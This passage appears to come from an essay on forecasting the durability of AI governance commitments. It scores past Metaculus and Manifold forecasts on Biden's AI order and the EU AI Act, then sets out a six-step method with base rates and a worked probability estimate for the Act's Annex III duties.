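Metaculus sets a "spot scoring time" for each question, an early moment at which it also scores the forecast at that point. This was 22 January 2024 for the order question (three days after it opened), 13 October 2023 for the question on foundation models, and 14 December 2023 for the one on the reporting duty. To compare the platform with the commentators of 2023, a scorer should use the probabilities from those dates rather than the headline figures of 88.5%, 99% and 3%.

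Late forecasts weren't always accurate, though. Metaculus reran the reporting question for a single day in *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), with bots allowed and every forecast weighted equally. On 1 November 2025, more than nine months after the duty had lapsed, the 106 participants gave a 15% chance that it would be in place at the end of the year. The forecast on the original question was 5% that day. Some participants may have thought that the Commerce Department could still finish its rule, but others had probably not checked whether the duty was still in force.

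### Taking the 88.5% apart

Suppose someone had given 88.5% on the order question in January 2024, when it opened. The election was then about even. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024), a blog post on prediction markets, reported that Metaculus and the betting site PredictIt were both at 50-50, while Manifold favoured Biden and another market, Polymarket, favoured Trump. The forecast has to combine both results of the election:

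P(yes) = P(Trump wins) × P(yes if he wins) + P(Trump loses) × P(yes if he loses)

With a 50% chance of a Trump victory, and a 97% chance that Trump would revoke or amend the order after winning, this becomes:

0.885 = 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × x

The forecaster must have thought the order had an 80% chance of being revoked or materially amended even if Trump lost.

Hardly anyone expected a Democrat to revoke the order, so nearly all of that 80% must reflect the chance that it would be "materially amended". That figure could be reasonable, since a Democratic president would have had until November 2028 to revise an order on a fast-moving technology. But a revision could also have made the order stricter. A second Biden order that added new duties might have led to the same "yes" as Trump's cancellation, so a forecast on this question doesn't show how likely the order was thought to be weakened.

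The forecasters in the rows below hold the same views about the election and about Trump. They differ only on what a Democrat would do, and that difference has a large effect on the score.

| Chance of revocation or amendment if Trump loses | Overall forecast | Brier score after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 73.5% | 0.07 |
| 80% | 88.5% | 0.013 |

The last forecaster scores about eighteen times better than the first because of a belief about a Democratic presidency that never happened. Few people tried to forecast what would happen under one. Manifold's market *If Harris is elected, will there be an executive order or legislation* had one trader before the election voided it.

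The 88.5% from the 31 Metaculus forecasters was their last figure, so it doesn't show what they believed in January 2024. If they gave it after the election, when Trump's victory was certain, it was simply the chance that he would act. That looks too low for so public a promise, so perhaps some of the 31 had not updated their forecasts.

The reporting question avoids both difficulties. It is conditional on the election result, so forecasters did not have to predict who would win. Its resolution rule lists what companies must report, so a stronger reporting requirement would count as survival and a cancelled one would not. This question was more useful than the one about the whole order to anyone in 2023 who wanted to know whether the order's toughest provision would last under Trump.

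### Platforms and commentators on the same events

Commentators noticed at least as early as the platforms that a president could revoke the order. Tom Wheeler and Paul Barrett mentioned it in panels within days of the signing, and Metaculus opened its question on revocation 81 days after the signing. The platforms added a numerical forecast, a deadline and, for the reporting duty, a separate treatment of the election. None of the 30 panel entries had any of these for revocation.

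After the election, the two groups were hard to tell apart. Samuel Hammond thought a repeal on day one was likely, which scores between 0.16 and 0.02 if "likely" means 60% to 85%. The last Metaculus forecast scores 0.013, but its question also counted amendments and allowed almost four more years.

Manifold's *Will the AI compute/training reporting requirements in §4.2* gives a closer comparison, because it was based on a commentator's complaint. It quoted John Villasenor's objection to the order's use of the Defense Production Act. The market would resolve yes if someone filed a federal lawsuit against the requirements by the end of 2024 and at least one news article covered it. It had three traders and a final price of 47%, and Manifold resolved it no.

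| Forecast | Reading as a probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Newton Campbell: the order will likely meet court challenges | 60–85% | 0.36–0.72 |
| Manifold's three traders | 47% | 0.22 |
| Charles Blanchard: developers probably won't sue | 13–37% | 0.02–0.14 |

The probability assigned to Blanchard's "probably" comes from Sherman Kent's scale. Campbell's forecast was about the whole order, so the match is not exact, but a lawyer who had thought about the companies' incentives did better than a market in which three people had traded very small amounts. Manifold's *Will the compute cluster reporting requirements in Section 4.2*, on whether courts would reject the rules, had seven traders and stood at 11% in December 2024. No court rejected them, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.012.

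The commentators deserve more credit than RAND's crowd for their forecasts about Congress, although their scores are worse. In 2023, Anu Bradford called meaningful AI legislation in the near future "very unlikely". If that means 15%, since "very likely" is usually read as 85%, her forecast scores 0.02. RAND's crowd gave 1%, which scores 0.0001, but they did so in 2025, after seeing Congress pass nothing for another year and a half.

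The fair comparison for the dispute over foundation models would use the Metaculus probability from the days when commentators were most worried. The question was open on 27 November 2023, when David Meyer called the chance of the talks slipping into 2024 "pretty high". But the two forecasts were about different events, since Meyer's was about timing and talks that ran into 2024 could still have produced rules for foundation models.

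A small market's score can also depend on how a term is defined. Manifold's *Will the EU announce the creation of a new agency*, which covered the period before 2025, had five traders and stood at 32% before Manifold resolved it yes. That forecast scored 0.46, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. The resolver presumably counted the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, not a separate EU agency. On a stricter reading, the answer was no and the 32% forecast would score 0.10.

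### What nobody asked

No platform appears to have had a question on whether the EU would postpone the Act's duties, or on whether the United States would refuse to sign a later summit text. For two of the three commitments, these were the events that did most to weaken them or to show how weak they had become.

Both questions would have been easy to write. "Will the high-risk duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 August 2026?" has a clear deadline, and the EU's Official Journal would have settled it, while a list of signatories would have settled the other. Question writers instead concentrated on what governments might adopt next. *AI safety forecasting questions* (December 2023), a long list that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned, covers whether the EU or the US will audit AI companies, cap their computing power, sign a treaty with China or pass a regulation designed to slow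 AI.

One question on the list is whether the US or the EU will require leading AI companies to report their computing use "by 2025/2030/2050". With this wording, the answer can stay yes after a requirement ends. If the 2024 US reporting requirement counted, the answer became yes that year and stays yes for 2030 and 2050, even though the requirement ended in January 2025. The Metaculus question on reporting avoids this problem by specifying a single date.

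Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, also held a forecasting workshop focused on policies and agreements between AI companies. About 20 people took part, with five or six forecasting each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

The choice of topics also reflects who supplies the questions. The questions on foundation models and the UK summit come from Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), a series of eleven that draws on one organisation's newsletter. In October 2023 the news was about whether the Act would pass and what the summit would produce. Astral Codex Ten noted that forecasting in general "can only distribute probability between pre-selected outcomes", so a crowd cannot warn about a postponement unless someone has listed it as a possible outcome.

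Manifold's market *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety* had ten traders and stood at 56%. Its creator argued that France had appointed advisers hostile to regulating extreme risks, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and had reasons to join a race for advanced AI. This was a better guess about the direction of the Paris summit than any of the 2023 commentators made. But the market's rule for settling the question was poor. It compared the number of cancelled or denied commitments and proposals with the number of new ones, and if there were no new ones, the answer could depend on how the most-read news article portrayed work on existential risk.

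Questions about implementing the AI Act came later. Metaculus opened *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) on 18 November 2025. The question was whether the Commission would classify a model as posing systemic risk by the end of that year. It closed at 35% the next day, when the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties. Manifold's *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* covers formal action against a leading AI company in 2026, and a formal request for information would be enough for a yes. It stood at 63% in May, with eleven traders, and runs until 31 December.

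Experts surveyed in mid-2024 came closer to the cause of the Act's delay. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements about policy. They invited 203 people, and 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and industry experts took part. The participants largely agreed that keeping AI regulation workable would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details.

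That fits a law whose dates moved because standards and national authorities were late. But it can't be scored as a forecast of postponement, because it describes what matters without predicting what will happen. Where the survey covered likelihood, participants answered on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Industry participants, who had to prepare for the duties, gave only two of the 22 answers in the first round and one of the 19 in the second.

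### How much so few questions can prove

Four questions have both a last probability and a recorded outcome: the order, foundation models, publication of the Act, and US legislation. On all four, the crowd thought the actual outcome more likely than not. If its probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of getting all four right was 0.885 × 0.99 × 0.84 × 0.99, or 73%. A much worse crowd, with a 75% chance of being right on each question, would have got all four right 32% of the time. The record therefore favours the better crowd by only a little more than two to one.

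A crowd would have to answer thirteen independent questions, all correctly, before the evidence favoured 90% accuracy over 75% by ten to one. Only one of the four questions is about a commitment ending, and it would also have counted an amendment that strengthened the order. The reporting question and Kalshi's market would bring the total to six, but both depended on the same presidential decision.

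## How to forecast whether a commitment will last

The most useful question that any platform asked about durability in 2023 was Metaculus's narrow one about companies' duty to report. It covered one provision, named a date, and stated the condition on which the forecast depended. A forecaster can treat any commitment the same way, in six steps:

1. Split the commitment into provisions.
2. For each provision, list who can end it, delay it, or starve it of money, staff or attention.
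3. Find a base rate, meaning how often something happened in comparable past cases.
4. Mark the dates when the danger peaks, such as elections, legal deadlines and budget rounds.
5. Adjust for the case.
6. Write resolution criteria that catch postponement and drift as well as revocation.

The criteria come last because a forecaster needs the earlier steps to know which endings they have to cover.

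### Provisions and the people who can undo them

Large laws often survive but lose some of their provisions. Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, some before they took effect and some with very little public notice. Anyone who predicted only that the law would survive was right but missed these losses. Scheffler partly blames "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass make it easier to weaken later.

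The EU AI Act may contain this kind of tradeoff. The two-year wait before the high-risk duties applied probably made the law easier to accept, but it also gave opponents time to ask for changes before any company had to comply.

The second step is mostly reading the legal text to see whose work each provision depends on. Four current provisions show how much this varies.

| Provision | Who can end it | Who can delay it | Who can starve it |
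|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for Annex III uses | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | The same three | Governments that underfund their authorities; standards bodies that finish late |
| Voluntary model testing under Trump's June 2026 order | The president; any company, for its own models | The agencies that run it | Congress, through agency budgets |
| California's duties on frontier developers | California's legislature; Congress, by overriding state law; courts | The same | The state, by not enforcing them |
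| Incident alerts under the Paris Call of November 2026 | Each signer, for itself | Each signer | Each signer, by sending none |

Forecasters tend to skip the last column because there is seldom an announcement when a provision is denied the resources it needs. That column mattered most for the AI Act, because the standards bodies fell behind long before anyone proposed changing the law.

### Base rates for executive orders

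About three quarters of all US executive orders have never been revoked. That figure is nearly useless for predicting whether an order like Biden's will last, because it includes orders that set up long-forgotten committees or gave federal employees Christmas Eve off.

A better comparison is how often new presidents revoke the executive orders of a predecessor from the other party. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. Clinton, Bush and Obama had signed about 930 orders between them, so their successors quickly revoked roughly 5%. This rate is also unstable. On his first day in 2025, Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda, compared with 45 orders revoked in the three earlier transitions combined.

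There is little research on the subject. The political scientist Sharece Thrower noted in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, that a recent book on executive orders cites her article as one of the only studies of how long they last. That article, *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), explains an order's lifespan by its fixed features and by changes in the politics around it. According to PoliSciData's *How Do Executive Orders Survive?*, Thrower applied survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event, to all orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. She found that the strength of a president's veto threat helps predict how long an order lasts.

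A sample of revoked orders can show what shortens an order's life, but not how likely a given order is to be revoked. The sample also includes more than 360 orders, most of them long obsolete, that Ronald Reagan revoked at once in 1986. These make up about 23% of the revocations, and leaving them out weakens the main results. Revoking an obsolete order has little in common with Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order.

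### Base rates for programmes and summit pledges

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes that the US Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The rates were higher after control of Congress changed parties, and eliminations jumped in 1981, Reagan's first year in office. Howell said the results correct a common belief among researchers that enacted laws last almost forever.

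The comparison with federal programmes suits some AI commitments much better than others. A federal programme usually funds somebody who will then defend it. The research computing pilot does this, and the government's model-testing institute at least has a budget. A duty to report training runs funds nobody, and the companies that bear its cost would be glad to see it end. Programme survival rates therefore probably overstate the chance that duties on companies will last.

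For declarations, the closest evidence comes from research groups at the University of Toronto that grade G7 and G20 members on selected summit pledges. Each member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, and the groups convert the average into a percentage. Long-run compliance is roughly 75% for the G7 and about 70% for the G20.

Those figures look better than they are. Partial compliance counts as 50%, so a summit with 40% full grades and 60% partial ones would score 70%, even though most of its promises were only partly kept. The graders also look at the period up to the next summit, usually about a year, which is too short to show whether a promise lasts. And they pick pledges that are specific enough to grade, which would exclude most of the Bletchley Declaration, though not its promise to meet again in 2024.

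### Base rates for delayed EU laws

Legislators have postponed dates in several recent EU laws, including the AI Act, after adopting them. The table shows what happened to each law after its first delay, because the forecast below depends on that history.

| Law | First delay | What happened to the new date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | One year, from May 2020 to May 2021 | It held, though in 2023 legislators gave older devices until 2027 or 2028 |
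| Deforestation | One year, from December 2024 to December 2025 | Legislators moved it by another year |
| Sustainability reporting | Two years, for companies that had not started reporting | It held, but legislators removed most companies from the law's scope |
| Corporate due diligence | One year | Legislators moved it by another year and narrowed the duties |

The last two delays came in a single "stop-the-clock" directive. Gazette.ie's *EU members back sustainability rules delays* explains that the Commission presented it as part of a package to simplify rules and boost competitiveness. National Law Review's *EU Sustainability Omnibus* (2025) notes that legislators adopted and published the directive in less than two months.

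Legislators postponed two of the four laws a second time, and only the medical devices law reached its new date without another delay or a large cut. But people remember these laws because of the trouble they caused. Legislators also delayed MiFID II, the EU's rulebook for financial markets, by a year, and it began to apply on the new date in January 2018. Adding that single case lowers the rate of second delays from 50% to 40%, so this base rate is rough.

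None of the five closely matches the AI Act. The medical devices delay came during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the sustainability laws had lost much of their political support by 2025. The deforestation law depended on a central IT system, much as the AI Act depends on standards, but its critics included the governments of countries outside Europe that export cocoa, timber and beef to the EU.

### The hazard rate

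A hazard rate is the chance that a commitment still standing at the start of a period ends during it. To find the chance that the commitment survives several periods, multiply the chances of surviving each one:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here hₜ is the hazard in period t and S(n) is the chance that the commitment survives n periods. If Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models has a 5% chance of ending in 2027, 5% in 2028 and 30% in January 2029, when the next president takes office, its chance of surviving all three periods is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.70, or 63%.

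A single average rate works badly for executive orders because the risk of revocation jumps when a new president takes office. Suppose two people in late October 2023 both gave Biden's order a 40% chance of ending within 15 months. The first spreads the risk evenly, so the monthly hazard h must satisfy (1 − h)¹⁵ = 0.60, which gives about 3.3%. The second puts 1% on the first 14 months, because Biden was not going to revoke his own order, and about 39% on the last month, which includes the inauguration.

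| Question | Even hazard | Hazard concentrated at the inauguration |
|---|---|---|
| Does the order end by 30 December 2024? | 38% | 1% |
| Does it end by 30 January 2025? | 40% | 40% |
| If it is still standing then, does it end in the next 12 months? | 34% | A few per cent |

The two forecasts agree on almost nothing except the second question. The order was still in force at the end of 2024, so on the first question the even-hazard forecast gets a Brier score of 0.14 and the concentrated-hazard forecast gets 0.0001. The last row matters more to a company deciding whether to build a compliance team. If Biden's party had won, the risk of the order ending would mostly have passed for four years, but someone using the average rate would have continued to think it equally likely to end at any time.

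Other commitments are most at risk at different times. A law with a start date is most at risk in the months just before it, when the cost of complying is imminent and legislators still have time to pass a delay. The AI Act's amendment entered into force six days before the first high-risk duties were due, and both deforestation delays also became law in the final weeks before the deadline. A declaration is most at risk when a new host writes the agenda.

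Pressure on commitments builds more slowly around budget rounds. The EU's next long-term budget starts in January 2028, a month after the Annex III duties take effect, so governments will be negotiating the money for supervising AI just as that supervision begins.

### Adjusting for the case

A base rate of 5% for revocation after a change of party would have been a poor forecast for Biden's order by the summer of 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal it. One way to adjust without simply guessing a new number is to work in odds:

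odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when the event is coming than when it isn't. Suppose that new presidents publicly promise to revoke 40% of the orders they end up revoking, and 0.5% of the orders they keep. These figures are invented, but a large gap between them is realistic, because candidates rarely mention executive orders by name. The ratio is 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80. A chance of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying by 80 gives odds of about 4.2 to 1, or 81%. That is the chance of revocation if Trump wins, so it still has to be multiplied by his chance of winning.

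The forecast moved far from the base rate here because the evidence was rare and specific. A general complaint about "red tape" would have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1, since people complain of it as often with rules that survive as with rules that don't.

Forecasters can also check whether anyone benefits from the provision enough to defend it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which a sympathetic president acts alone on behalf of a weak group. The policy strengthens the group, and opposition to the policy then softens, so the order can last even though the next president could cancel it. The research computing pilot could build support this way, but the reporting duty could not, because it gave no organised group new resources or influence.

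Signs that share a cause should count as one piece of evidence. Trump's promise in Iowa, the Republican platform and the complaints from industry groups all came from the same opposition to the order. Someone who applied a separate ratio of 80 for each would soon be more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Criteria that catch more than repeal

Vague promises are hard to turn into forecasting questions. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to write a question on whether AI companies would break their own safety policies. This was hard because of wording such as a promise to make theft of a model's weights "unlikely", without giving a number or specifying who would judge.

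The post's criteria for reneging also work for governments. A company reneges if it formally retracts or weakens a specific commitment, which a scorer can check by comparing the old text with the new one. It also reneges if it fails to carry the commitment out, according to credible evidence from the company itself, a reliable news outlet, a government body or a recognised auditor. The first test covers revocation, postponement and narrowing, and the second covers non-implementation. Only statements that follow words like "will" or "shall" count as commitments, and doubtful cases go in the company's favour.

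To detect drift as well, the question writer has to choose a visible sign of it in advance. For the summits, a question writer in 2023 could have asked whether the text signed at the 2026 summit would mention loss of control, biological weapons or cyberattacks by AI. A text could pass this test with one empty sentence, but a crude rule agreed beforehand is fairer than arguing about the spirit of the declaration after everyone has seen the result.

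A forecasting question should also offer more than two answers when a commitment can fail in more than one way. "Will the AI Act survive?" combines at least four outcomes, which the forecast below treats separately.

### Will the Annex III duties apply on 2 December 2027?

The question is whether the AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses, as they stand on 5 December 2026 after amendment by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), will begin to apply on 2 December 2027. The answer is no if legislators move the date again, remove a use from Annex III, or drop or weaken a duty before then. Corrections of drafting errors don't count, and neither does late or weak enforcement, which needs a separate question.

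#### The outside view

Legislators delayed two of the five laws above (40%) a second time. Suppose there is also a 15% chance that they narrow the duties if they leave the date alone. The chance that the duties apply as written is then 0.60 × 0.85, or 51%.

#### The inside view

A second estimate follows the steps by which another delay would come about. The first delay came about because the standards were late, so the chain starts there:

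P(delay) = a × b × c + (1 − a) × d

P(apply as written) = (1 − P(delay)) × (1 − e)

The five inputs are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

The chance that important standards will still be missing in mid-2027 (*a*) is 70%. The standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and the European Parliament timeline shows only one finished standard by October 2026.

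*b*, the chance that the Commission then proposes another delay in time, is 45%. There is plenty of pressure for one. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the EU's deregulation too slow. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) promises more simplification of digital rules and refers to a proposal to postpone some duties on methane emissions, so the Commission is still willing to postpone deadlines. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, intends to continue a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. If Vera Lúcia Raposo was right to argue in Verfassungsblog that the first delay left the Act's main faults in place, the same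 complaints will return in 2027.

The evidence on the other side keeps *b* below 50%. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how Annex III systems affect fundamental rights. The template is for a duty that begins on 2 December 2027, and officials would have less reason to hurry if they expected that date to move. The Commission has also been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Those questions concern general-purpose models rather than hiring software, but such incidents make it more awkward to be seen relaxing any AI rules.

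The chance that Parliament and Council adopt such a proposal before the deadline, *c*, is 85%. Members of the European Parliament approved the first delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so few opposed it outright. Governments may be less united about a second delay. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected during the negotiations, Ireland called fixed, predictable extensions essential for legal certainty, which is hard to reconcile with repeated extensions. But Ireland also wanted other governments to consider a German idea for giving countries more time to set up their supervisors.

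The chance of a delay even if the standards are ready (*d*) is 5%. The chance that legislators narrow the duties without moving the date (*e*) is 15%, as in the outside view. A wider digital reform could narrow them, but Parliament and the Council would have to pass it within a year.

With these inputs, the chance of a delay is 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.05, which is 28%. The chance that the duties apply as written is 0.72 × 0.85, or 61%.

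#### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Input | Low, central, high | Forecast at the low value | Forecast at the high value | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: standards late | 50%, 70%, 90% | 67% | 55% | 12 |
| *b*: Commission proposes a delay | 20%, 45%, 70% | 74% | 48% | 26 |
| *c*: legislators adopt it in time | 70%, 85%, 95% | 65% | 58% | 7 |
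| *d*: delay despite finished standards | 2%, 5%, 15% | 62% | 58% | 4 |
| *e*: duties narrowed, date kept | 5%, 15%, 30% | 68% | 50% | 18 |

The Commission's decision matters most, about twice as much as whether the standards are late. Finding out what officials plan to do if the standards committees fail is therefore more informative than following the committees all year. The forecast ranges from 27% if all five inputs take their least favourable values to 87% if they all take their most favourable. These are outer limits, because all five inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

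#### The forecast

The outside view, based on five cases, gives a 40% chance of a delay, and the inside view, based on five guesses, gives 28%. There's no good reason to trust either much more than the other, so the forecast is the midpoint, 34%.

| Outcome on 2 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| The duties apply as now written | 56% |
| They apply on that date, but legislators have narrowed them | 10% |
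| Legislators have moved the date | 34% |
| Legislators have repealed the duties | Under 1% |

A reasonable range for the first row is 40% to 70%, so a company would be unwise to plan for only one outcome. The wording of the question also matters, because the forecast should be 66% if the question is only whether the date will hold.

The forecast should change during the year. The first amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). At that pace, the Commission would have to propose a second delay by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect in time. If it has proposed nothing by then, *b* might fall to 30%, *c* to 80% and *e* to 5%, and the inside view would rise from 61% to 78%. It would not go much higher, because a delay can pass faster than that. The sustainability delay took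 under two months, and the Commission proposed both deforestation delays in October for deadlines in December, so the duties will not be fairly safe until the autumn.

France also elects a president in April 2027. Its government was among those that wanted lighter rules in 2023, so the result could affect *b* and *c*, but the direction isn't obvious.

Even if the duties apply on time, authorities may not enforce them. A companion question could cover how many member states have a working supervisor on 2 December 2027, and whether the EU's Official Journal lists standards on risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give 56% to the main question and much less to this one.

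### A pledge that nobody has to repeal

The same procedure gives a very different kind of forecast for a non-binding pledge such as the Paris Call. The chance that a signer formally withdraws within a year is perhaps 2%, because withdrawing attracts attention and staying requires no action. A forecast that a signer will stay would therefore score well but give almost no information about whether signers are honoring the pledge.

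It is useful to forecast whether the signers will do something, such as send each other an alert about a serious incident by the end of 2027. Toronto's compliance figure of 70% to 75% is a starting point, but it averages partial and full compliance with more specific pledges, so the chance of a clear yes should be lower. A forecaster could start at 50%, then raise the estimate if a signer set up a contact point and lower it if the next meeting had another subject.

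A summit commitment's durability depends on whether people still pay attention to it from one meeting to the next, since there is no legislature to watch and no deadline for a proposal. If a subject has a 70% chance of staying on the agenda each time the host changes, its chance of lasting through three changes is 0.70³, or about 34%. The Bletchley Declaration's focus on frontier risk survived the first change of host but had mostly disappeared after the second.

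### Errors the procedure guards against

Each of these mistakes appears somewhere in the commentary, the forecasting questions or the later accounts of the three commitments.

| Error | Example | Step that guards against it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a package as one thing | Judging Biden's order only by its 448 days, though its computing pilot continued | 1 |
| Watching only the people who can repeal a measure | Following the Parliament and Council while the standards bodies fell behind | 2 |
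| Pointing out a risk without estimating it | "Executive orders can be reversed" | 3 |
| Treating a date in a law as a fact | Writing that the AI Act "will" apply from 2026 | 3 and 4 |
| Spreading the danger evenly | Giving an order the same risk in every month of a presidency | 4 |
| Counting the same evidence several times | Treating a candidate's promise and the party platform as independent | 5 |
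| Counting a strengthening as decay | The Metaculus question on whether the order would be "materially amended" | 6 |
| Counting a successor as survival | Crediting Biden's reporting duty with Trump's voluntary tests | 6 |

The procedure can still produce a bad forecast if the list in step 2 leaves out an important cause, as it would have for someone in 2023 who hadn't considered that standards might be late. A partial remedy is to reserve some probability for unlisted causes, which is *d* in the forecast above. Another is to ask people who do the work, such as members of standards committees, what usually goes wrong.

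### Can three cases support any rule?

The order, the declaration and the Act are only three cases, all about AI and all from the same six weeks. Each lost some durability within three years, but that rules out few estimates of how often commitments do so. Even if the cases were independent, all three would lose durability 12.5% of the time if the chance for each were 50%, and 6% of the time if it were 40%.

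The three cases aren't independent. The revocation of Biden's order and the American refusal to sign in Paris both followed from the 2024 election, and worries about competition with the United States contributed to the European delay. All three commitments were also made when public alarm about AI was high and tested after governments had turned towards growth, so they may provide only as much evidence as one or two independent cases. If serious AI accidents happen in the next few years, commitments could become stricter, and a forecaster who had learned from 2023 only that AI commitments weaken would be repeatedly wrong. Part of the AI Act did become stricter in 2026, when legislators added bans.

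The objection defeats any rule of the form "AI commitments last about two years". It weakens the procedure less, because the procedure doesn't use the three cases to estimate a rate of decay. Its numbers come from presidential transitions, 2,059 federal programmes, decades of summit pledges and other delayed EU laws. The three cases show how commitments can fail, and one example is enough to show that a type of failure is possible, such as a law staying in force while its start date moves.

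The other half of the reply is weaker, because the larger samples cover different subjects and each is a poor match for AI policy in some respect. We don't yet know whether the procedure beats an informed guess, and only forecasts recorded before the outcome can settle that. California's and New York's frontier AI laws, Trump's June 2026 order and the Paris Call are all recent enough to use. Recording a probability and a date now for each of about a dozen of their provisions would test the procedure better than any further study of 2023.
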